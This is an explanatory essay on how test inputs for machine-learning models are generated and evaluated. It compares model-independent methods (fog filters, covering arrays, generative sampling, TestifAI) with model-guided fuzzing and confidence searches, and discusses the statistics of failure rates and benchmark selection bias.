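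For now, it probably makes sense to use a measured operational profile to test how a model performs for honest users, and to test it against attackers separately. An error rate weighted by that profile can hide a weakness against attackers, just as it can hide a weakness in rare weather.

Suppose one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest payments and misses 20% of fraud. Its overall error rate is 0.52%. If fraudsters all switch to a method that always evades the detector, it misses all fraud, but its overall error rate rises only to 0.60%. The bank therefore needs to report the error rates for honest and fraudulent payments separately.

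A profile of recent fraud can still be useful for short-term forecasts. If fraudsters usually take three weeks to find a gap in a new detector, last week's cases may predict next week's losses fairly well. But those cases would be a poor basis for deciding whether to keep the same detector for a year.

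## Generating tests without the model under test

Adding fog to photographs gives the same pictures whichever classifier will read them, whereas PGD gives different ones for every classifier. Test generation is model-independent if the tester could swap the model under test for another and the inputs and their expected answers would stay exactly the same. (A generator that uses random numbers has to use the same ones both times for this comparison.)

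Black-box tests can still depend on the model under test, because the term often means only that the tester can't see the model's parameters and gradients. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) uses it in this sense for a method that searches for realistic images on which two classifiers disagree. The method runs both classifiers on candidate images to decide where to search next, so swapping either classifier would change the images. Software engineers also use the term for tests that come from a description of the inputs alone, as in *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023), and these tests don't depend on the model.

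### One attack at three levels of access

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tried to fool programs that answer questions about a paragraph of text. They added a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph that did not change the correct answer.

For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the procedure first replaces "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", so that the question asks about something else. It then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park". About 50 hand-written rules combine the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts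 the right answer. This leaves up to five approved sentences.

So far no step has used the model. A method called AddOneSent stops here and adds one approved sentence at random, which makes it model-independent. AddSent runs the model with every approved sentence and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddAny drops the grammar and starts from ten random words, which it replaces one at a time according to the model's output probabilities. That can take thousands of queries per question. The scores below are averages over four systems and measure how well the answers match the correct ones, with 100 as the maximum:

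| Added text | Use of the model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 76 |
| AddOneSent | None | 43 |
| AddSent | To choose among up to five sentences | 31 |
| AddAny | To build the text word by word | 7 |

The model-independent version lowered scores by almost three-quarters as much as AddSent did. On twelve systems that Jia and Liang had not used during development, it reduced the average score from 75 to 48. The method assumes that such systems generally match words more than meanings, but this assumption doesn't make the tests depend on any particular model. If the designers had kept adjusting their rules until one particular system failed, however, that system would have shaped the tests even though the finished program never queried it.

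Human scores fall when only the worst of several results counts. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 with AddOneSent, but 79.5 with AddSent, which counts the worst result from up to five versions of each question. Much of that drop is ordinary carelessness, since someone who slips at random on 5% of questions will slip at least once in five tries 23% of the time.

### Where the model can influence a test

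The model under test can influence how testers make, select and order inputs, when they stop testing, and how they judge the outputs. AddAny uses the model to make inputs, and AddSent uses it to select them.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepGini, which orders tests by putting the inputs on which the model is least confident first. The order makes no difference to someone who runs every test. But suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 tests, and sorting moves 40 of those failures into the first 100. A tester who can label only the first 100 outputs would then see a failure rate of 40%, instead of the overall 5%.

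Stopping rules can instead lower the reported failure rate. Suppose a tester plans 100 tests but stops if the first 20 contain no failures. For a model that fails 5% of the time, testing stops early in 36% of trials, and the reported failure rate averages about 3.6% across all trials.

Every test requires the model's output, but the judging depends on the model only when its output also sets the standard. This happens, for example, when the oracle compares the model's answer on a foggy photograph with its answer on a clear version of the same photograph.

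Coverage-guided testing, which tracks how much of a model's behaviour the tests have exercised, can use the model at several of these points. Testers can use the coverage measure to decide how to change inputs, which seeds to choose, what order to run tests in and when to stop. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on this method.

Whether a test imitates ordinary use or an attack is a separate matter, so all four combinations exist:

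| Purpose | Generated without the model | Generated with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | ImageNet-C applies fixed corruptions such as fog | DiffGAN searches for realistic images on which two classifiers disagree |
| Adversarial | AddOneSent adds a human-approved distracting sentence | PGD follows the model's gradient |

DiffGAN counts as operational testing because Aghababaeyan and colleagues intend it to help organisations choose between models of similar accuracy, with no attacker involved. Operational testing can also use gradients, as Speth, Jasper and colleagues do in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* to look for realistic test cases. Their motivating examples include traffic sign classifiers.

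### Changing seeds and carrying over the answer

The simplest independent method applies a fixed change to each seed. A basic fog filter blends every pixel $x$ with the brightness $w$ of the fog:

$$x' = (1-k)\,x + k\,w$$

where $k$ is the thickness. Take a digit with brightness 0.1 on a background of 0.9. Fog with $w=0.8$ and $k=0.5$ turns these into 0.45 and 0.85, which halves the contrast. A blur filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

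Text is harder to change safely because most edits to a sentence alter its meaning. Jia and Liang decided against paraphrasing for this reason. Arif and colleagues use small edits such as synonyms, typing errors and contractions, and measure the strength of a change by the number of edits.

The tester also needs expected answers. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) explains that a learned program infers its rules from data, so there may be no complete specification to check it against. Labelling by hand is slow, but testers can avoid some of it by using metamorphic relations, which are known connections between the correct answers to two related inputs. For example, adding fog to an image of a road sign leaves the sign's meaning unchanged, while mirroring the image changes "turn left" to "turn right".

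Let $g$ be the change to the input and $h$ the matching change to the answer. The tester runs the model on the seed $t$ and on $g(t)$, and records a failure if

$$M(g(t)) \neq h(M(t))$$

This requires no labels. If the relation is valid, a violation proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong, though not which one.

The count can still differ from the true number of errors. The sign classifier described at the start misread 30 of 1,000 signs in clear weather and 75 in fog. Suppose that, of those 30 signs, it misread 20 the same way in fog and read the other 10 correctly. The relation would flag 65 signs, of which 55 are new errors and 10 are signs the model read correctly in fog. It would miss the 20 repeated errors.

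If the seeds are labelled, the relation can instead use the seed's label $y$ to give $h(y)$ as the expected answer for $g(t)$. A thousand labelled photographs and 215 weather settings then give 215,000 labelled tests, and the expected answers no longer depend on the model's output.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Fog and blur may each be harmless alone but hide a sign together. Suppose the carmaker wants to test rain, fog, darkness, blur and dirt on the lens, each at three levels: none (0), light (1) and heavy (2). There are $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and applying each to 1,000 photographs produces 243,000 images.

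Pairwise testing, as Kuhn, Lei and Kacker explain in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, requires only that every pair of levels from different conditions occur together in at least one test. Five conditions form $5 \times 4 / 2 = 10$ pairs, and each pair of conditions has $3 \times 3 = 9$ pairs of levels, which makes 90 in total. Each test sets all five conditions and therefore covers 10 of the 90, so the carmaker needs at least nine tests.

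Nine tests are not enough, because they could cover every pair of levels only if no pair repeated, which is impossible. Each level of each condition would have to occur in exactly three tests, so any given test would share its rain level with two others, its fog level with two others, and so on for all five conditions. These would have to be ten different tests, because a test that shared two levels with the given one would repeat a pair, but there are only eight other tests.

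Eleven tests are enough. The digits below give the levels of rain, fog, darkness, blur and dirt, in that order:

| Pattern | Tests |
|---|---|
| All clear | 00000 |
| 01112 and its shifts | 01112, 20111, 12011, 11201, 11120 |
| 02221 and its shifts | 02221, 10222, 21022, 22102, 22210 |

A covering array is a set of tests in which, for any two conditions, every pair of levels appears at least once. With three levels per condition, anyone can check this by choosing two conditions and finding all nine pairs. Twenty conditions at three levels have about 3.5 billion combinations but only 1,710 pairs of levels. The smallest possible size of a covering array is generally unknown, according to the US standards institute NIST, but software can build reasonably small ones. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) reports that the size of its test sets grows only logarithmically with the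 number of parameters.

The argument for testing only pairs of values comes from ordinary software. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a web server in which single values caused roughly 40% of failures and interactions between two values caused another 30%, so pairwise tests would have triggered about 70% of the failures. Three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%.

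It is unclear how well this carries over to learned models. In an ordinary program, a bad pair of settings often causes a failure every time. A classifier may misread only 8% of signs under fog and blur, so each test needs many photographs. With 1,000 each, the eleven tests take 11,000 images, still far fewer than the 243,000 needed to test all 243 combinations. The array also leaves most three-way interactions untested, because the five conditions have 270 triples of levels and eleven tests can cover at most 110.

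### Sampling from a generative model

Filters only produce conditions that somebody has thought of. Another approach is to train a generative model on real data and draw new inputs from it. Dola and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses each image into a few numbers and another rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes these numbers towards independent standard normal distributions. For 64 by 64 pixel images of simple shapes, six numbers replaced the 4,096 pixel values. Five of the six visibly controlled horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the sixth carried no information.

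Input distribution coverage uses this compressed space to measure an existing test set. It discards images that don't resemble the training data, compresses the rest, and calculates the share of possible feature combinations they cover. A carmaker could use it to find gaps in a collection of photographs before any classifier exists.

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same space to generate tests. For handwritten digits, the compressed version has nine numbers. The method divides the range of each number into 20 intervals of equal probability and builds a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of intervals for any three of the numbers. Each of the 84 triples has $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations, and a test covers only one per triple, so the array needs at least 8,000 tests. The algorithm used 14,658, compared with 512 billion for every combination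 of all nine. For each test, the method draws a point from the chosen intervals and turns it into an image.

The method can also target rare images, because a point's distance from the centre of the space indicates how unusual it is. If a point falls outside the chosen range of distances, a solver moves it within its intervals until it fits. In the experiments, a random image had about a one in 10,000 chance of falling in the rarest region. An hour of random sampling for digits produced 1.5 billion candidates, and the 158,000 that fell in that region covered 88% of the combinations. CIT4DNN covered all the combinations with about 16,100 tests in 74 seconds.

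CIT4DNN generates test images without using the classifier under test. Its covering array doesn't depend on the data set either, so testers can reuse it for any generative model with the same number of dimensions. But the new images have no labels, so the method depends on classifiers to judge the outputs. Dola and colleagues run two classifiers and count a failure when they disagree.

The two digit classifiers disagreed on 5.2% of images from the region that contains 99% of the distribution, and on 19.6% from the rarest region. For steering angles in a driving simulator, the disagreement rate was 6.0% in both regions. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, a 2025 paper on a competing method, objects that CIT4DNN targets rare inputs instead of a model's weaknesses, which rare inputs may not expose. The steering result supports this objection,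 but the digit result counts against it.

The disagreements are hard to interpret because the generated digits may be harder than real ones, or some may not be recognisable digits at all. The digit classifiers have error rates of 0.95% and 1.47% on ordinary test images. They can only disagree when at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2.4% of those images. They disagreed on generated digits at more than twice that rate, even in the common region.

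Using the models to steer the search does not necessarily find more disagreements. *SINVAD* (2020) describes a search through the same kind of compressed space, which Dola and colleagues compared with CIT4DNN. Guided by the classifiers, SINVAD found 842 disagreements on common digits in five hours. One pass of CIT4DNN found 671, and two passes found 1,339 in 50 seconds.

### TestifAI: measure some combinations, predict the rest

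TestifAI, which Arif and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, replaces many of the tests with predictions. The user chooses perturbations, each with a strength from 0 to 5. Three perturbations give $6^3 = 216$ settings: one with no change, 15 with one perturbation, 75 with two and 125 with all three. TestifAI runs the model on the 91 settings with at most two perturbations, then trains a random forest on the results to predict those for the other 125.

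One of its five test cases is a classifier for German traffic signs, with 97.6% accuracy on 12,630 photographs. The perturbations are darkening, video transmission errors and blur. Measuring all 216 settings takes 2.7 million runs of the classifier, and measuring the first 91 takes 1.1 million.

A simpler way to predict accuracy under two combined perturbations is to multiply the accuracies under each, but this counts the errors on unchanged images twice. If accuracy is 90% under one perturbation and 80% under the other, the rule predicts 72% under both, assuming independence. An object detector in the study scores 82.2% on unchanged images. Two harmless perturbations should not change that score, but the rule predicts 67.6%. Dividing the product by the accuracy on unchanged images would correct the double counting, though the random forest doesn't need the rule.

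Across the five test cases, more than 90% of the estimates for single settings were within 0.1 of the measured accuracy, and Arif and colleagues reported errors below 7% for groups of settings. The hardest group contained only settings that the forest had not been trained on, with all three perturbations at strength 3 or more, and its largest error was 0.109. Errors of that size matter for a safety case because if the forest predicts 90% accuracy and the true accuracy is 80%, the model makes twice as many mistakes as expected.

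The forest also can't predict an accuracy lower than the worst of the 91 measured settings, because it averages outcomes it has already seen. If three perturbations together do more damage than any two, its estimate will be too high. Arif and colleagues recommend measuring some of the three-way settings when a tester suspects such an effect.

Some of these steps use the model and others don't:

| Step | Use of the model |
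|---|---|
| Choosing perturbations and strengths | None |
| Changing the images | None |
| Running the 91 settings | Yes, as in any test |
| Deciding when a setting has had enough images | Yes |
| Setting the expected answers | None, since the seeds have labels |
| Training the forest | Yes, through the recorded results |
| Predicting the other 125 settings | No new runs |

Test generation depends on the model under test only through early stopping. TestifAI runs images in batches of 100 and stops once the score has varied by less than 0.005 over the last three batches. This cut the traffic sign runs to 458,000, 83% fewer than for all 216 settings, but on CIFAR-10 it only reduced 900,000 runs to 845,000. The published rule may explain the small reduction on CIFAR-10. A batch of 100 always scores a whole percentage, so scores that vary by less than 0.005 must be identical, which is rare unless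 the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. Switching early stopping off makes the tests fully independent of the model but requires the extra runs.

### Fair comparisons, weights and confidential models

Independent tests treat every model alike. Jia and Liang ran two systems, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, on text that AddAny had built against each of them:

| Text built against | Match-LSTM's score | BiDAF's score |
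|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | 7.6 | 57.1 |
| BiDAF | 58.4 | 4.8 |
| Neither (AddOneSent) | 39.0 | 45.7 |

Each system looks far worse on the text that AddAny fitted to it, so only the last row compares them fairly. The same bias arises when a company tests a new model on failures collected from the old one, because the old model fails on all of them by construction.

Testers can also weight the results by the operational profile. TestifAI's overall score gives every setting equal weight, so settings with all three perturbations make up 58% of it. If each perturbation occurred in 10% of drives, independently of the others, all three would occur together in only 0.1% of drives, and the 91 measured settings would cover the other 99.9%. The carmaker could then calculate its expected error rate almost entirely from measurements. In reality, darkness, dirt and bad weather tend to come together in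 winter, so the share of drives with all three would be higher, but a profile can include this correlation.

The people who write the tests do not need access to the model. A buyer or regulator can prepare the tests before the supplier has finished training, then send the inputs without the expected answers. The supplier never has to reveal the model's parameters.

### How many tests a low failure rate takes

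Independent tests don't concentrate on a model's weak points, so it takes many of them to show that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests from the profile is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

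Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,000 if one test fails. At ten seconds per label, labelling 30,000 tests takes 83 hours. Showing a rate below one in a million would take more than 8,000 hours.

Testers can't shorten this by making thirty foggy versions of each of 1,000 photographs. The 30,000 images would show only 1,000 different signs, and a model that fails on one version of a sign will probably fail on others. The eleven-test covering array doesn't give such a bound either, however many photographs it uses, because it doesn't draw conditions in proportion to their frequency. A search steered by the model may find a failure much sooner, but the formula doesn't apply if it finds none.

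The bound also assumes that nobody has fitted the model to the tests. If developers find four failures in 30,000 tests, fix them and rerun the same tests, passing them all no longer shows that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

### Fixed sets wear out

A test set saturates when most models pass nearly all of it. Suppose two models have true failure rates of 0.5% and 0.2%. On 1,000 tests, they should fail about five and two tests, respectively. If their errors are independent, the better model has about a one-in-six chance of failing at least as often as the worse one. A larger or harder test set would separate them.

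A test set leaks when its questions or answers enter a model's training data. If 200 of 1,000 tests have leaked and the model gets all of those right, a true accuracy of 90% will be measured as 92%. Publishing a test set makes it useful for comparing models but makes a leak more likely.

If a model may have memorised particular tests, testers usually generate new ones from the same specification. This is easy with methods that don't use the model under test. For example, a new random seed changes the simulated fog in an image, and CIT4DNN can rearrange the columns of a covering array to produce different images with the same coverage. However, a model can also learn patterns that the generator repeats across tests, and new tests from the same generator may not reveal this.

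Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with distracting sentences added to its training paragraphs, generated by the same procedure as for the tests but without the crowdworkers. BiDAF's score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the fake answers and moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning. On this version, the retrained system scored only 39.2, against 34.3 for a system without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. New tests from the original specification would not have revealed this, because they would also have put the added sentence last and used the usual fake answers.

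Testers therefore have to vary the specification as well as the random seed. Paul and colleagues describe a later variant, AddSentDiverse, which can insert the distracting sentence anywhere in the text. Scores from a new specification aren't comparable with old ones, so testers have to rerun the older models on the new set. The carmaker can also keep some tests private and regularly replace them with recent road photographs, which don't have the patterns that generators produce.

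## Generating tests from the model's own behaviour

Finding a rare failure takes many tests if the tester chooses them without looking at the model's responses. Using those responses to choose tests may greatly reduce the number needed, because some photographs that the model still classifies correctly are closer to failure than others. Gradient attacks use these differences to imitate an attacker. Software engineers have developed other ways to use them, often to look for failures that could happen in ordinary use.

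### Neuron coverage

Engineers who test conventional programs often measure what share of the program's statements their tests have run, since a faulty statement that never runs can't cause a failure. This doesn't carry over to a neural network, which usually runs the same code on every input. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, therefore counted neurons. A neuron is a small unit inside the network that outputs one number for each input. As Guo and colleagues explain, a neuron counts as covered once its output exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$ on at least one test. For a test set $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

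$$NC(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \text{output of } n \text{ exceeds } \tau \text{ for some } x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Suppose the sign classifier had only four neurons, the threshold were 0.5, and a tester added these three images one after another:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 50 sign | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Same sign in thin fog | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 50% |
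| Same sign in thick fog | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 75% |

The thin fog adds no coverage, while the thick fog covers the second neuron. With a threshold of 0.75, coverage would stay at 25% throughout. Coverage doesn't depend on whether the model reads any of the three signs correctly. Testers who use it to look for failures hope that unfamiliar activity inside the network often goes with mistakes.

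### A fuzzing loop

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. DeepHunter is a well-known tool that uses coverage to guide this process for neural networks. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, use a modified version of it, which works as follows:

1. Put every test image that the model labels correctly into a queue.
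2. Choose an image from the queue.
3. Apply a random change, such as fog, rain, blur or a shift in brightness.
4. Run the model on the changed image.
5. If the model gets the label wrong, save the image as a failure and keep it out of the queue.
6. If the label is right and coverage has increased, add the changed image to the queue. Otherwise discard it.
7. Return to step 2, and stop after 15,000 rounds or when the queue is empty.

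Step 6 makes the search cumulative. A foggy image that the model still handles correctly can go back into the queue and receive motion blur in a later round, so the fuzzer can reach a harmful combination one change at a time.

The choice in step 2 affects which failures turn up. DeepHunter lowers an image's chance of selection each time it uses that image. If it has already changed image $s$ a total of $g(s)$ times, the chance is

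$$P(s)=\max\bigl(1-g(s)/\gamma,\ p_{\min}\bigr)$$

With $\gamma=20$ and $p_{\min}=0.1$, the chance falls to 0.5 after ten changes and stays at 0.1 from the eighteenth onwards. But every altered copy starts with a count of zero, so one photograph with many successful copies can still dominate the queue. Vekariya and colleagues instead limit the number of changes per original photograph to about 100. With that limit, the fuzzer found failures from 78% of the available photographs, compared with 65% under DeepHunter's rule and only 7% with TensorFuzz, an older tool that prioritises recently altered images.

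Newer tools also replace neuron coverage. One measure in the same study, latent space class dispersion (LSCD), uses the list of numbers that the network computes near its output for each image. Averaging these lists over the training images of a class gives the centre of that class. The fuzzer keeps an altered image of a 50 sign if it lies further from the centre for 50 signs than the image it was made from. Other measures estimate how surprising an input is given the training data. Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, pursue three kinds of coverage at once, because raising one can lower another.

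### Searching by confidence

A more direct method is to follow the model's confidence. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, give each image $x$ with expected label $y$ a fitness score:

$$f(x)=p_y(x)-\max_{i\neq y}p_i(x)$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to label $i$. If the classifier gives a 50 sign 0.70 for "50" and 0.20 for "80", the score is 0.50. An altered version with 0.55 and 0.40 scores 0.15. The model reads both correctly, but the second is closer to failure, and a negative score means that the model has made a mistake.

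The search is evolutionary, so it needs no gradients. It works in the compressed space of a generative model, where a list of numbers represents each image. It starts with 25 slightly altered copies of one list, turns them into images, runs the classifier on them and keeps the ten lists whose images score lowest. To replace the other 15, it joins the first part of one surviving list to the last part of another and adds random noise. If a round brings no improvement, the search doubles the noise. It ends at the first failure or after 250 rounds.

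Testers can also use confidence to choose among existing inputs, which avoids generating anything. DeepGini, mentioned earlier for putting the least certain inputs first, measures uncertainty as

$$G(x)=1-\sum_i p_i(x)^2$$

Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.185, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 0.655. Calculating this requires the model's probabilities, which an outside tester may not have. Rahman and Eisty's method, in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025), requires only labels. They train a substitute to imitate the model, make many slightly damaged copies of the substitute, and pick the inputs on which the copies most often disagree with the substitute. They report that this finds failures sooner than the selection methods they compared it with.

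### Does higher coverage mean more failures?

Researchers began to doubt neuron coverage soon after it was introduced. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to increase neuron coverage, then checked whether the tests exposed errors, looked natural and produced failures across different classes. Guo and colleagues report that the results cast doubt on neuron coverage as a target, since raising it could make tests worse in other respects.

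Their survey covers 19 such empirical studies, and the results are mostly discouraging for neuron coverage. The earliest found that test sets with high coverage exposed many errors mainly because they contained adversarial examples. On natural inputs, coverage was not significantly related to the error rate. Later studies found little connection between coverage and a model's robustness. Measures of surprise did better in several comparisons, though not consistently.

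In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) compared testing measures with accuracy on six CIFAR-10 models. They split 1,000 images at random into 40 sets of 25 and correlated the sets' scores on each measure with the model's accuracy on them. A useful measure should be high where accuracy is low, giving a correlation near −1. For neuron coverage on unaltered images, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.69, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer failures. For a distance-based measure of surprise, they were between −0.79 and −0.93 on unaltered images, but only between −0.04 and −0.40 on images with corruptions such as blur.

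Changing the threshold in the definition can even reverse the sign of the correlation between neuron coverage and accuracy. For one of the six models on corrupted images, the correlation was −0.65 with a threshold of 0.25, but 0.43 with a threshold of 0.75. A tester who doesn't already know where the model fails can't tell which threshold to trust.

The largest recent comparison is by Vekariya and colleagues, who ran 84 fuzzing campaigns that combined seven coverage measures, three rules for choosing images and four data sets. They found that the choice of measure made little difference to the coverage reached or to the benefit of retraining on the failures. Their results also contain an odd pattern. Fuzzing guided by neuron coverage was worse at raising neuron coverage than fuzzing guided by LSCD, which doesn't look at individual neurons:

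| Data set | Neuron coverage of original test set | Failures found with neuron coverage | Failures found with LSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 69.5% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 57.5% | 76.5% | 81.1% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 52.2% | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 63.1% | 66.2% |

If the measure that guides the search hardly affects the outcome, the outcome may depend mostly on the fog, blur and other changes made to the images. The study didn't test this because every campaign used some form of coverage. A test would need to include a fuzzer that applies the same changes but chooses at random which images to keep.

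The evidence for selecting tests by the model's uncertainty is stronger. Among the studies that Guo and colleagues survey, Weiss and colleagues found that DeepGini, an uncertainty measure, was faster than coverage measures and better overall at ranking failures first. Ma and colleagues found a moderate to strong correlation between uncertainty and misclassification. However, when a model is confidently wrong, selecting by uncertainty will rank those failures last.

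### How many of the failures are real?

A search that rewards misclassification will also reward images that have no correct label. It may turn a 3 into a scribble, or into a clear 8 that the test oracle still labels as a 3.

In 2021, Dola and colleagues proposed an automatic check that rejects an image if an autoencoder can't rebuild it accurately. This can catch the scribble but not the 8, which looks like an ordinary digit. Riccio and Tonella later compared such checks with human judgement. According to Guo and colleagues, the pair found that test generators often produce valid inputs but frequently change the correct label. The automatic checks mostly agreed with people but struggled on complex data sets.

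Maryam and colleagues had 364 people judge the failures from their evolutionary search. Two people looked at each image and either named its class or said that it didn't belong to the domain. These are the totals over three types of generative model and two sizes of random change:

| Images | Failures found | Judged valid | Valid with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 338 | 203 | 103 |
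| House numbers | 379 | 132 | 54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 351 | 173 | 84 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 371 | 320 | 149 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 380 | 349 | 244 |
| Total | 1,819 | 1,177 | 634 |

Only 35% of the reported failures were therefore clearly mistakes by the classifier. The worst result was for images of house numbers generated by a diffusion model with large random changes. That search reported 95 failures, of which 22 were valid and 4 still showed the original number. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because an image counted as valid only if both people agreed.

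Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across all the generators that larger changes harm validity or labels, but they may still do so in a particular case. With the same diffusion model and images of house numbers, small changes produced fewer failures (66), but 15 of them kept their label.

Fuzzers that alter images directly face a similar problem, because changes accumulate as an image passes through the queue. Li and colleagues allow any change to a small share of the pixels, or a limited change to many. This stops the whole image from being obscured, but it still allows the few strokes that turn a 30 into an 80. Vekariya and colleagues set no strict limit on pixel changes, because realistic weather can alter an entire image.

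### What the search costs

Each round of the evolutionary search generates 25 images and runs the classifier on each. From the average number of rounds that Maryam and colleagues report, we can estimate how many images it took to find one genuine failure, meaning a valid image with its original label:

| Search | Images generated | Failures | Genuine failures | Images per genuine failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
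| Digits, autoencoder, small changes | 607,000 | 4 | 2 | 304,000 |
| Digits, autoencoder, large changes | 156,000 | 99 | 36 | 4,300 |
| House numbers, diffusion model, large changes | 31,000 | 95 | 4 | 7,900 |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion model, large changes | 31,000 | 87 | 37 | 830 |
| Pizzas, diffusion model, large changes | 23,000 | 73 | 63 | 360 |

Diffusion models need fewer images but produce them slowly. At the reported 1.2 seconds per house-number image, finding each genuine failure takes about 2.6 hours if the model generates one image at a time. People then have to check the failures, since the search can't separate the genuine ones from the rest.

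The running time of coverage-guided fuzzing depends mostly on the coverage measure. On CIFAR-100, 15,000 rounds took Vekariya and colleagues about two hours with LSCD and 40 hours with neuron coverage. A finer version of neuron coverage, which divides each neuron's range into 1,500 sections, took six and a half days. The outcomes were so similar that the extra time seems to bring very little benefit.

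The CIFAR-100 model is 74% accurate, so it fails on 2,600 of its 10,000 test images without any search, and the fuzzer leaves these images out of its queue. Searching is more useful for the traffic sign model, which fails on only 38 of 12,631 ordinary test images.

### Failure counts are not failure rates

The fuzzing campaigns produced 190,984 failing images from the other 12,593 traffic signs. We can infer very little from this count about how often the model will misread a sign on the road, because the count grows with the number of rounds and includes many altered versions of the same photographs.

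Dividing the failures by the number of images tried wouldn't show which model is safer, because the search is designed to return to places where the model is weak. Suppose one model fails only when a particular glare hits a particular sign, once in a million drives, and another fails on 1% of all drives in rain. A fuzzer that finds the glare can make 10,000 slightly different copies of that one failure, while it might record only 2,000 failures for the second model before it stops. The first model would have five times as many recorded failures even though it is much safer.

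Ghamizi and colleagues make the same objection to counting generated failures, because near-copies of a known failure are easy to produce. They judged that 16 of 30 papers on testing deep learning models relied on unsuitable measures of success, including such counts. To estimate a failure rate from a directed search, the tester must know how likely each failing input is to occur in use and how the search selected it.

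### Ranking models on one model's failures

Like the text that AddAny fitted to one system, tests chosen by one model's failures can't rank that model fairly against another. Suppose models A and B both take 10,000 ordinary tests. A fails 200, B fails 500, and they fail 80 of the same ones. The scores depend entirely on which tests the tester then keeps:

| Tests kept | Number of tests | A's score | B's score |
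|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 98% | 95% |
| Those that A failed | 200 | 0% | 60% |
| Those that B failed | 500 | 84% | 0% |
| Those that either failed | 620 | 68% | 19% |

On the 200 tests that A failed, B looks far better than A, although B fails two and a half times as often overall. Keeping every test that either model failed preserves the correct order, because the set then includes all of each model's failures. But the scores are far too low, and the order isn't reliable for a third model whose failures weren't used to select the tests.

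The traffic sign model scores 99.7% on its ordinary test set but 1.1% on the images that fuzzing collected because the model failed on them.

### Humanity's First Exam

Some public benchmarks use the same kind of selection and then freeze the result. A recent example is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which has 544 questions that people should find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

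Five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each tried every original question four times, and a question qualified only if they made at least one error. The variants had to pass a similar filter with seven models. An original question and its variants then stayed in the set only if at least three of four people solved the original.

Requiring only one error in 20 attempts is a lenient filter. If each of the five models answers a question correctly 95% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one attempt fails and the question is included. The exam therefore contains some questions that the older models usually got right, and newer models would do well on those even without any improvement.

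The five best of 18 models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measure consistency by collecting six answers to each question. If $c$ of the six are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

$$\text{pass}^4=\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

This gives a question a score of 1 if all six answers are correct, but only 1/3 if five are. A family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers it from 1 to 1/3. The five best models average 86% on this measure.

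Much of that drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. If a model had an independent 99% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get all 16 right for 85% of families. With a 97% chance, it would do so for only 61%. The best models get all 16 right for more families than this at similar accuracy, so their errors must cluster on a few questions. The stricter score is still useful for anyone who wants to run the same task thousands of times without checking the results.

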